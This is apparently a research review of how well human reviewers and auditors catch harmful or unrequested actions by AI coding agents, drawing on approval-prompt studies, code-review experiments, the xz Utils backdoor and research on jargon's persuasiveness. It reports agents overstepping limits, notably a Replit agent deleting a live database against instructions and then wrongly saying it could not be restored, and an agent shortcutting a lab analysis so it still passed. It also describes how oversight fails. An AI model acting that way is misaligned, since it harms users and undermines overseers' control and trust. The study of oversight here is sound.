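The other experiment described the agent's actions in everyday language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people had to allow or deny each of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved those 40.3% of the time.

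Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveler might well welcome. The approval rate for the other actions was 32.4%. Twelve participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages, although the task required neither.

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful or unrequested actions | Share of these approved |
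|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 40.3% |

The studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. But in the two smaller experiments, harmful requests were common and sessions were short, so participants had more reason to stay alert. Anthropic's study is closer to ordinary work in this respect, since most people who approve commands all day rarely see a dangerous one.

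### Why do users reject plans but approve commands?

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

In March 2026, Anthropic had put the approval rate at 93%. A rise to 97% means refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become less careful over those months, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users and tasks may have changed.

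One possible explanation for the gap between plans and prompts is that harmful commands are rare, so even careful users have few to refuse.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A wrong approach is easy to see in a plan, but a single command may show little about where the work is heading.

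Plans also appear less often than command prompts and contain more ordinary language, so both fatigue and incomprehension could contribute to the gap. Users who ask for a plan may already be more careful. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others.

### Commands that nobody reviews

The approval rate covers only the prompts that users still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node command, which in practice permits almost everything, because a program in either language can delete files or send data elsewhere. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter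 of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People can't catch a command that runs without a prompt, so in manual use they probably catch a smaller share of dangerous commands overall than they do at the prompt. Auto mode ignores broad rules of this kind so that the classifier still checks the commands.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

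Those percentages cover only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they are not rates for ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison does show that manual approval failed to prevent some serious harm outside the laboratory too, but it doesn't show whether the users read the prompts.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

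Wu and colleagues also asked their 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands, "without close review". Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out that careful code reviewers do this less often.

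Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without reviewing them closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who knew about the risks reported less careful review. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or cause other serious damage, also reported less close review than other developers for six of the seven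 types of action.

All these figures are self-reported, and a quick approval isn't necessarily a mistake. A developer who has seen the same harmless command many times has little reason to study it again. The question also didn't cover which actions respondents had already allowed in their settings. Some people may agree with more statements than others, which would make awareness of incidents and loose approval appear related. The survey therefore describes habits and can't show how often people catch a dangerous command.

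People can also overstate how careful they are. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. That is hard to reconcile with testers approving 86% of clearly dangerous commands, although the two groups were different and "more carefully" may still not mean very carefully.

Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to agree, so fatigue may make people more willing to approve what they know they don't understand.

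## Do trained reviewers do better in code review and system administration?

Code reviewers have advantages over people who face approval prompts, because they can take their time, they see the whole change, and most of them program for a living. But when researchers planted security flaws in code and did not mention security to the developers reviewing it, the share who reported a flaw ranged from 3% to 65%, depending on the flaw.

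### Developers looking for planted flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) recruited 146 people for an online code review in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional programming experience. All participants knew the study was about improving code review, but not that it was about security. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations.

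The code contained one of two flaws, which the researchers assigned at random. Both come from failing to check what a user types. In one version, the program copied an employee's ID into a database query, so an attacker could change the query by typing query code instead of an ID. This attack, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other version, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

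Of the 80 people whose code had the SQL injection, 52 (65%) reported it, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) whose code had the unchecked number reported that flaw. According to Braz and colleagues, finding such flaws doesn't take deep security expertise. But SQL injection has a recognizable look, and many who caught it called it common and easy to notice. To catch the unchecked number, reviewers had to work out for themselves what someone might do with a negative value.

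The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. The remaining 60 (41% of all participants) still missed the flaw.

This second look gives a rough way to separate attention from knowledge, which Anthropic's study of approval prompts couldn't do. In the same model, catch rate = *a* × *k*, where *a* is now the share of reviewers who are looking for security problems and *k* is the share of those who recognize the flaw. If the warning made everyone look, *a* rose to one and *k* equals the final catch rate, which was 81% for the SQL injection (65 of 80) and 32% for the unchecked number (21 of 66). On that assumption, not looking for security problems explains 13 of the 28 initial misses for the SQL injection, but only 7 of the 52 for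 the unchecked number.

The true *k* is probably higher, because some people didn't look properly even after the warning. People who thought they had already found the vulnerability could skip the second review. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check whether participants took the task seriously, and eight people mistook it for the vulnerability. When asked why they had missed the unchecked number, 10 people blamed a lack of attention and 6 blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

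Years of professional experience had no clear link with finding the flaw. Developers did better if they reviewed code often or said they actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing code.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested the effect of instructions on separate groups. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program copied the failed query and the user's private details into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no special instructions, and another was told that the researchers were interested in security problems.

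| Planted flaw | Caught with no mention of security | Caught after a warning or instruction |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% (52 of 80) | 81% (65 of 80) |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% (14 of 66) | 32% (21 of 66) |
| Private details in a log (2022) | 3% (1 of 33) | 46% (19 of 41) |
| Passwords protected with MD5 (2022) | 21% (7 of 33) | 61% (25 of 41) |

In the 2021 rows, the last column counts the same people after their second look. In the 2022 rows, it describes a different group.

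Two other groups received the security instruction and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, and the other had only the seven relevant to this code. Both covered the two planted flaws, but neither made a significant difference. With the short list, 19 of 41 developers caught the logging flaw, the same number as with no list.

According to the paper's summary, the one-sentence instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the increase in the catch rate. Across both flaws and all three instructed groups, the catch rate rose from 12% to 54%, about four and a half times, which is still a large effect for such a short instruction.

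The participants' explanations suggest that the instruction reduced inattention but did not make up for a lack of knowledge. Without it, people who missed the logging flaw mostly said they had been concentrating on something else or had overlooked the code. One who missed the MD5 flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." With the instruction, those who missed the MD5 flaw mostly said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The only person who caught the logging flaw without the instruction worked at a bank that sends its staff warning emails about this mistake.

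Both experiments excluded people who showed no sign of doing the task, so the catch rates may be higher than ordinary reviewers would achieve. Every participant also reviewed code that contained a flaw, so the experiments didn't measure how often these developers would object to sound code. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 30 hired developers searched a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

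### Understanding the change

Outside experiments, reviewers rarely know what kind of problem they are looking for. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing developers, surveying 873 programmers and testers, and sorting 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those pointed out simple logic errors, and five concerned security.

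The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding what a change did and why its author had made it. Survey respondents said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of a review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. When interviewees complained about lack of time, Bacchelli and Bird could always trace the complaint to the effort of understanding the code.

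Developers who knew the files often skipped the written description and went straight to the code, while those who didn't know the files used the description to learn what had changed and why. So the people who relied most on the author's account were the least able to check it. Some developers found the descriptions unhelpful, and one complained that authors may mention a single change when they have made several. These authors were human coworkers, but Gong and colleagues found the same fault in agents' pull requests.

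Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review. Most didn't at first mention security as a focus. Participants named lack of training and knowledge as the main difficulty in checking for it.

Reviewers' attention also depends on which file the code is in. In slides that summarize several studies, Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file on the screen in more than half of reviews. When they moved on, they went to the next file in order almost 40% of the time. They were also about half as likely to discuss test files as the production files submitted with them, because developers see test code as less important.

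### The xz Utils backdoor

An attacker exploited this blind spot in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the project for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024, Jia Tan added several files and described them as test data. Some of them hid part of a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected servers.

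The first version caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. In March, Jia Tan replaced two of the files and wrote that the originals contained random data from the author's own machine, while the new ones used a constant seed (a fixed starting number for the random generator) to make them easier to reproduce. Making test data reproducible is good practice, and a programmer would have easily understood the explanation. But it was false, and someone would have had to try to recreate the files to find that out.

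Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor through its side effects. He noticed that remote logins to a test machine used a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz Utils and published his findings on March 29, 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable Linux releases.

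One case isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers catch problems. Jia Tan could also add files without anyone else's approval, so it is unclear whether any reviewer read the explanation closely and believed it. The case does show that being able to follow an explanation doesn't protect an expert if checking it takes more work than anyone has reason to do.

### When someone else has commented first

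Reviewers may also see comments from other people or an AI before forming an opinion. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review short programs with planted problems, which ranged from duplicated code to serious bugs. The developers did 24 reviews from scratch. For another 24, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own.

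Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether or not they started from the AI's review, even though that review already included 42% of them on average. Those who started from the review kept 89% of the AI's points, concentrated on the lines it had flagged, and found hardly any of the planted problems it had missed. One problem the AI missed was a function that should have converted numbers to base 16 but used base 8.

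The AI-assisted reviews were longer and raised more issues, but the extra issues were mostly minor. Their comments covered 371 different lines of code in total, compared with 484 for the unaided reviews. Two independent reviewers can each catch what the other misses, but they do so less if both look mainly in the same places.

For another 24 reviews, Tufano and colleagues wrote comments identifying every planted problem, but told the developers that an AI had written them. The developers usually kept all the comments. They saved no time, because they still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code, and they were no more confident in their reviews.

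GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would miss fewer problems. But reviewers might trust a better model even more, and so find even fewer of the problems it misses. The researchers suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have finished their own.

A previous reviewer's comment, like the security instruction, can help people find the kind of problem it mentions. In a test with one Java change, 21 developers saw a comment about a particular kind of bug, and 13 of them found a second bug of the same kind. Only 2 of the 17 who saw no comment found it. The comment made no clear difference for a different kind of bug. 14 of the 21 who saw the comment found that bug, compared with 14 of the 17 who didn't.

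In these experiments, the researchers never gave reviewers a false description of the change. Comments and instructions clearly affect where trained reviewers look, but the results don't show whether a false description would convince them that harmful code is safe.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Agents make a change harder to understand because they produce a lot of code, and the person responsible for it may not have written any of it. One developer who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues described their understanding of such code as "very surface level". They had once spent a good while working out how to change something as small as the font size.

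Asking an agent to fix a mistake can add to the reviewer's work, because the agent may change other parts of the code as well. Several developers therefore felt they had to review everything again after each correction. The more problems a reviewer finds, the more she has to reread, which gives her less incentive to keep looking.

The developers used shortcuts to deal with this. Many reviewed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the results were similar. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a "complete black box". That would require tests for every effect that matters. In the museum's case, a test that measured only the database's speed would still pass after the agent had deleted the donation records.

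Some developers were much stricter with code that had to fit into a larger system. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another said they checked agents' code more strictly than a person's for this kind of work. For prototypes, developers were happy to let the agent work with few restrictions.

These interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked the developers how they reviewed code but did not test how many mistakes they caught. An experiment could measure this by planting flaws in agent-written code and making some of the agent's descriptions accurate and others false.

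### Does outside approval make changes safer?

System administrators change the settings, databases and networks of systems already in use. Many large organizations require someone outside the team, often a manager or a committee called a change advisory board, to approve these changes. The board usually judges a written request that describes the change, its risks and the plan for undoing it.

DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, examined formal outside approval in its 2019 *State of DevOps* report. It found no evidence that this approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes to live systems that cause problems and need a fix. Organizations that required it were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, which released software slowly and took a long time to recover from failures.

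DORA's data come from surveys, so respondents estimated their own failure rates. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since an organization might set up a board because its changes kept failing. Even so, if boards caught a large share of bad changes, organizations with boards should have had noticeably fewer failures, unless their systems were riskier to begin with.

One likely explanation is that the board knows less about the change than the people who made it. Its members read a description of the change and have little time to check whether it is accurate. Slow approval may also encourage teams to release many changes together, which makes each release harder to check. DORA recommends having colleagues review changes during the work and using automated tests to catch problems early.

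These boards reviewed changes requested by people, who could answer questions and whose reputations suffered if a request was misleading. A board that approves an agent's requests would be just as removed from the system but would lack those safeguards.

No published study seems to measure how often system administrators misjudge the commands, firewall rules or configuration changes that an agent proposes. We can't assume that the catch rates for code review apply, because the effect of an administrative action often depends on things that aren't on the screen. Many firewalls, for example, apply the first rule that matches a connection and ignore the rest. An administrator could correctly read a new rule as "block this address" and still be wrong about its effect, because an earlier rule already lets that address in. In Braz and colleagues' code review experiments, by contrast, the code on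 the screen contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaws.

### Auditing an agent's work afterwards

An auditor who reviews an agent's work afterwards can see what the agent did and examine the results. Passi and Singh (2026) describe how hard this still is for experts in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks.

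In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and with it off. Tracking software had already estimated each fly's speed in every frame of a video. The agent was supposed to average the speeds for each fly, then average the results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the average, so the final numbers fell within the laboratory's margin of error and passed.

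The scientists found the shortcut only when they reconstructed what the agent had done. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer. An auditor who checks only the result will therefore miss a faulty procedure that happens to produce acceptable numbers.

The lead researcher also described a mistake that a reviewer can miss even after looking at the data. In this task, an agent labels each frame of a fly's walk by whether a leg is on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

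The researcher had a quick check for some other mistakes. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't alternate, there is an error early in the analysis. But the lines can alternate perfectly even when every label is off by one frame. To catch that error, the auditor has to know that counting works differently in the two languages and think to check for it.

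These scientists knew the subject and the correct method, and testing agents was their job. They also had time to reconstruct individual runs. Passi and Singh describe cases that the laboratory recognized and give no error rate, so readers cannot tell how many similar mistakes the laboratory missed.

The length of the record is another obstacle. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages in a log of 7,230 words. Reading the log for this one trivia question would take about half an hour at a normal speed, and checking it would take longer. Other records of an agent's work may be scattered among plans, tool calls and stored memory.

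For an audit, the recorded commands and their results are better evidence than the agent's summary of them. Passi and Singh advise against relying on such a summary because a model's explanation of its own steps can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Even a coherent explanation may not help the auditor understand what happened.

No one seems to have published an error rate for human audits of agents' system administration either, but researchers could measure one by planting harmful actions in otherwise ordinary logs.

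### Told that the data was gone

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted the deletion and told him he couldn't get the data back because Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, didn't work for databases. Lemkin could see that the records were missing, but he had no immediate way to check the claim about recovery. Programming skill might not have helped him much, since the answer depended on how Replit stored its customers' data.

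Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the database. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on records that still existed or spent days rebuilding them. The false claim may simply have been a mistake about how the feature worked, but it came right after the agent had frankly admitted fault, which could easily have made it more believable.

A trial run was a good way to settle the question here, but restoring an old copy can overwrite newer data, so a careful administrator would first restore it somewhere separate. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would keep the databases agents use during development apart from live ones. That makes a similar deletion less likely, but it doesn't make an agent's claims about recovery more reliable. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of an irreversible error,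 although Lemkin got his data back.

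## Does technical wording make a wrong account more convincing?

Technical detail can make a bad explanation more satisfying to people who lack the knowledge to judge it, though usually not by much. But difficult wording can also make readers think less of a text or its author. Psychologists have found both effects, mostly by asking people to rate different versions of a text.

### Neuroscience that explains nothing

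In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) had people rate explanations of psychological findings from −3 to +3. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it (the "curse of knowledge"). Good explanations gave a reason, such as people's trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less, while bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

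Among 81 people without training in neuroscience, the irrelevant detail raised the average rating of circular explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 but made almost no difference to ratings of good ones. It also raised the ratings that 22 students in a neuroscience class gave to circular explanations. The 48 neuroscience experts rated circular explanations about the same either way, and they rated good explanations lower when the detail was included.

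Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, reproduced part of this pattern. They tested 430 people online, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations among those with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. But they found no clear sign that it raised ratings of circular explanations more than ratings of good ones.

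Their classroom data showed yet another pattern. Over 15 years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the circular one's. This pattern emerged only after about 400 students had taken part. In the online study, ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations, so a small experiment with a few texts could easily give a misleading result.

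A related claim, that a picture of a brain makes a text more credible, has weaker support. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran 10 experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When their results were combined with the original data, the estimated effect was 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

Words do more than pictures to make an explanation convincing, but they needn't be technical. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that plain references to the brain worked as well as neuroscience jargon. People also rated longer explanations higher, but length didn't fully account for the effect of mentioning the brain. The apparent link to a respected science may impress people more than the difficult vocabulary does.

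A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth and colleagues cite, found that irrelevant neuroscience raised laypeople's ratings of explanations by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations when researchers asked how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood it, but only 0.09 when they asked whether people agreed with the text or found it convincing. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of readers who see the neuroscience are more satisfied than the average reader who doesn't, and about 54% are more convinced, compared with 50% for both if it had no effect. However, most of the experiments on convincingness tested brain images, so wording may have a larger effect than the 54% suggests.

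### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two pieces of research from 0 to 100 after reading only their abstracts. The abstracts came from published papers on food sharing among foragers and on how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper. Neither abstract had anything to do with sequential effects.

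The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points on average, but the effect depended on the reader's field.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

Only the last two changes are too large to attribute to chance. Experience reading research didn't weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of database commands may be no better at judging one than a reviewer who has approved only a few.

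Eriksson didn't test the participants' mathematical ability, and people who choose scientific subjects may differ from others in more than training. But the result, like those of the neuroscience experiments, suggests that relevant knowledge protects people where general education doesn't.

### When difficult words backfire

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) found that needlessly long words made a worse impression. In the first experiment, 71 Stanford students each read part of an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit the applicant. Some read the original text, and others read versions in which Oppenheimer had replaced either every noun, verb and adjective or every third one with its longest synonym in a thesaurus.

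On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance), the original texts averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the most complex −2.1. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Its test statistic implies that chance alone would produce differences this large about 9% of the time, not less than 5% as printed. A separate correlation between complexity and rejection does narrowly pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

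Replacing words mechanically can also make a text clumsy, so Oppenheimer tried the reverse. Students read the opening of a sociology dissertation abstract, either as written or with its long words replaced by shorter ones. They rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original.

Jargon can also make readers feel that they haven't understood. An experiment in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman and colleagues, 2020) found that jargon made texts about science harder to process, even when the texts defined the terms. It also reduced readers' interest and their sense of understanding. Bullock and colleagues (2019) found that jargon made people more resistant to persuasion and less willing to support a new technology. Both studies had 650 participants, so they may share a sample.

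On this evidence, the museum's office manager might see "dead tuples", feel uneasy and refuse. A false account could be riskier for her in plain wording. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* describes an "easiness effect" from earlier research, in which readers of jargon-free texts overestimate how well they understand the subject.

### Jargon in place of a missing reason

Cruz and Lombrozo tried to reconcile these findings in *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality* (2024). Studies in which jargon helped had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were, while those in which it hurt had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible they were.

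Cruz and Lombrozo varied all of this in three experiments with about 2,200 people. One text explained a supposed link between scented candles and bladder cancer. The circular version said only that the candles change how bladder cells replicate. The complete version described how chemicals from the candles attach to genetic material and damage it, and the minimal version fell between the two. The jargon included "base excision repair", one way that cells mend DNA. The table shows how jargon changed the average rating on a seven-point scale.

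| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

*Small enough to be due to chance.

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and they still scored well below complete explanations in plain words. In the experiment where jargon replaced plain words in circular explanations, people found the text both harder to understand and more satisfying.

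The longer version of this research, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, adds six experiments to explain why. Laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation, but when the explanation contains an authoritative term, they assume that the term fills the gap, although they don't know what it means. Participants rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when they contained jargon. The effect persisted when the researchers used invented words, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis", so readers can't have been learning anything from the terms.

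Jargon made the writer seem more expert, which may partly explain why it made circular explanations more satisfying. Perceived expertise can't be the only reason, because jargon also made writers of complete explanations seem more expert without making those explanations more satisfying.

This account fits the 2008 results, in which neuroscience helped circular explanations but not good ones. It also fits Oppenheimer's results, because long synonyms make text harder to read without supplying a missing reason. Väth and colleagues' online study fits less well, because the benefit wasn't clearly confined to circular explanations. Eriksson's study fits least well, because a meaningless equation improved the ratings of abstracts that came from well-regarded papers and weren't circular. Perhaps readers outside the sciences felt that the research lacked rigor and took the equation as a sign of rigor,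 but nobody has tested this.

Cruz and Lombrozo also found two ways to weaken the effect. After reading a circular explanation, some participants had to answer a question that only a complete explanation would have let them answer. Others had to explain the phenomenon themselves. Each task reduced the extra satisfaction from jargon by very roughly half. Before writing their explanations, people who had read jargon had a higher opinion of their ability to explain the phenomenon than people who hadn't. In a subsample that the researchers analysed, 78% of the explanations these people then wrote contained no jargon.

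### Judging the expert instead of the testimony

Readers who can't judge what a text says can still judge who wrote it. *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) tested this with 54 mock jurors, who watched an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff said he had developed cancer from exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs, and one expert testified for each side.

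The researchers varied only the plaintiff's expert. He said "liver disease" in one version of the testimony and "hepatomegaly" and "hepatomegalocytosis" in the other. The two versions were about equally long, and four graduate students in molecular biology judged that they conveyed the same information. The expert either had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, or had degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. The defense's expert always had impressive credentials and gave complex testimony.

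| Testimony | Credentials | Votes for the plaintiff | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | Impressive | 11 of 12 | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 10 of 16 | 49% |
| Simple | Impressive | 9 of 14 | 53% |
| Simple | Modest | 10 of 12 | 70% |

The votes alone are weak evidence. The table's counts are calculated from the percentages the paper reports. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the first two rows about 18% of the time, not 0.1% as the paper states. The jurors' estimates support the conclusion better. The expert with impressive credentials was far more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but had no advantage when it was simple.

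The impressive expert was also more persuasive in technical language than in plain language (96% against 53%). The modest expert was less persuasive in technical language, although that difference could be due to chance. So jargon may make a source more persuasive only if people already respect that source.

Cooper and colleagues explain their result with a theory that people are persuaded either by examining the arguments or by relying on shortcuts, such as the speaker's reputation. People rely on shortcuts when they lack the motivation or ability to examine the arguments. In an earlier experiment on motivation, students heard a proposal for compulsory final exams. Students it wouldn't affect judged the proposal largely by whether a national commission or a high school class had written it, while those it would affect responded to the quality of the arguments.

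Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors want to reach the right verdict, and that complex testimony leaves them unable to assess it. They didn't show this directly. Jurors answered about seven of ten true-or-false questions correctly whichever version of the testimony they had heard, although the questions mostly tested their memory of what the experts had said.

A reviewer who lacks motivation does not pay attention to an approval prompt, and one who lacks ability does not understand it. Either problem can lead the reviewer to trust the source, but higher stakes would correct only inattention.

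Relying on credentials makes some sense in court, because a better-qualified expert is more likely to be right. It works badly for an agent's requests, because the same agent writes both the harmful and the harmless ones. A reviewer who goes only by the agent's reputation cannot tell them apart, so she will refuse the same share of each. If she approves 97% of all requests, she catches only 3% of the harmful ones. Prompt injection makes this worse, because an agent she trusts passes on the attacker's instructions in its own words.

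### From ratings to approvals

Most of these experiments measured how satisfying, comprehensible or intelligent a text seemed. Cruz and Lombrozo say little is known about how such ratings affect real decisions. An office manager could find a request unsatisfying and approve it anyway to get back to work, or find it satisfying and still ask a colleague. In several of the first experiments, jargon made participants more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true.

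The few studies in which people had to make a decision found different effects. In Oppenheimer's study, long words made students less likely to admit an applicant. In Cooper and colleagues' study, the effect of complex language on jurors depended on who used it. Temple University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*, a commentary on courtroom language, describes an experiment in which jurors were more likely to vote guilty when they heard the same facts in jargon. The commentary suggests that the jurors mistook their confusion for suspicion of the defendant, but they may instead have found the technical testimony more authoritative.

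The texts differ from agents' accounts too. The circular explanations were empty and the equation was irrelevant, but neither was false. No participant read a fluent account that misstated what a command would do. None of the texts was written by an AI, unlike those in newer experiments on AI explanations. The readers were all people, although AI judges may have a similar weakness.

Technical wording may keep a reviewer from noticing that an account lacks a good reason. If the museum's agent had written "delete these customers because they are old", the office manager would probably have asked why that was a reason to delete anyone. "Prune stale rows and vacuum to reclaim dead tuples" gives no better reason, but she may assume that a database specialist would find one in it. Asking her to say in her own words which customers will be deleted, and why, might expose the missing reason. It would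 not help if the account gave a complete and plausible but false reason.

The protection that expertise gives probably carries over as well, but only in the relevant subject. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor later found that scientists from other fields were still susceptible to irrelevant detail. A good programmer who doesn't know databases may therefore be impressed by an account of database internals as easily as the office manager.

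Oppenheimer also found that when readers had an obvious, irrelevant reason for finding a text difficult, they stopped counting the difficulty against the author and even overcorrected in the author's favor. A developer used to how agents write might likewise think "agents always write like this" and dismiss the unease that would otherwise have made them check.

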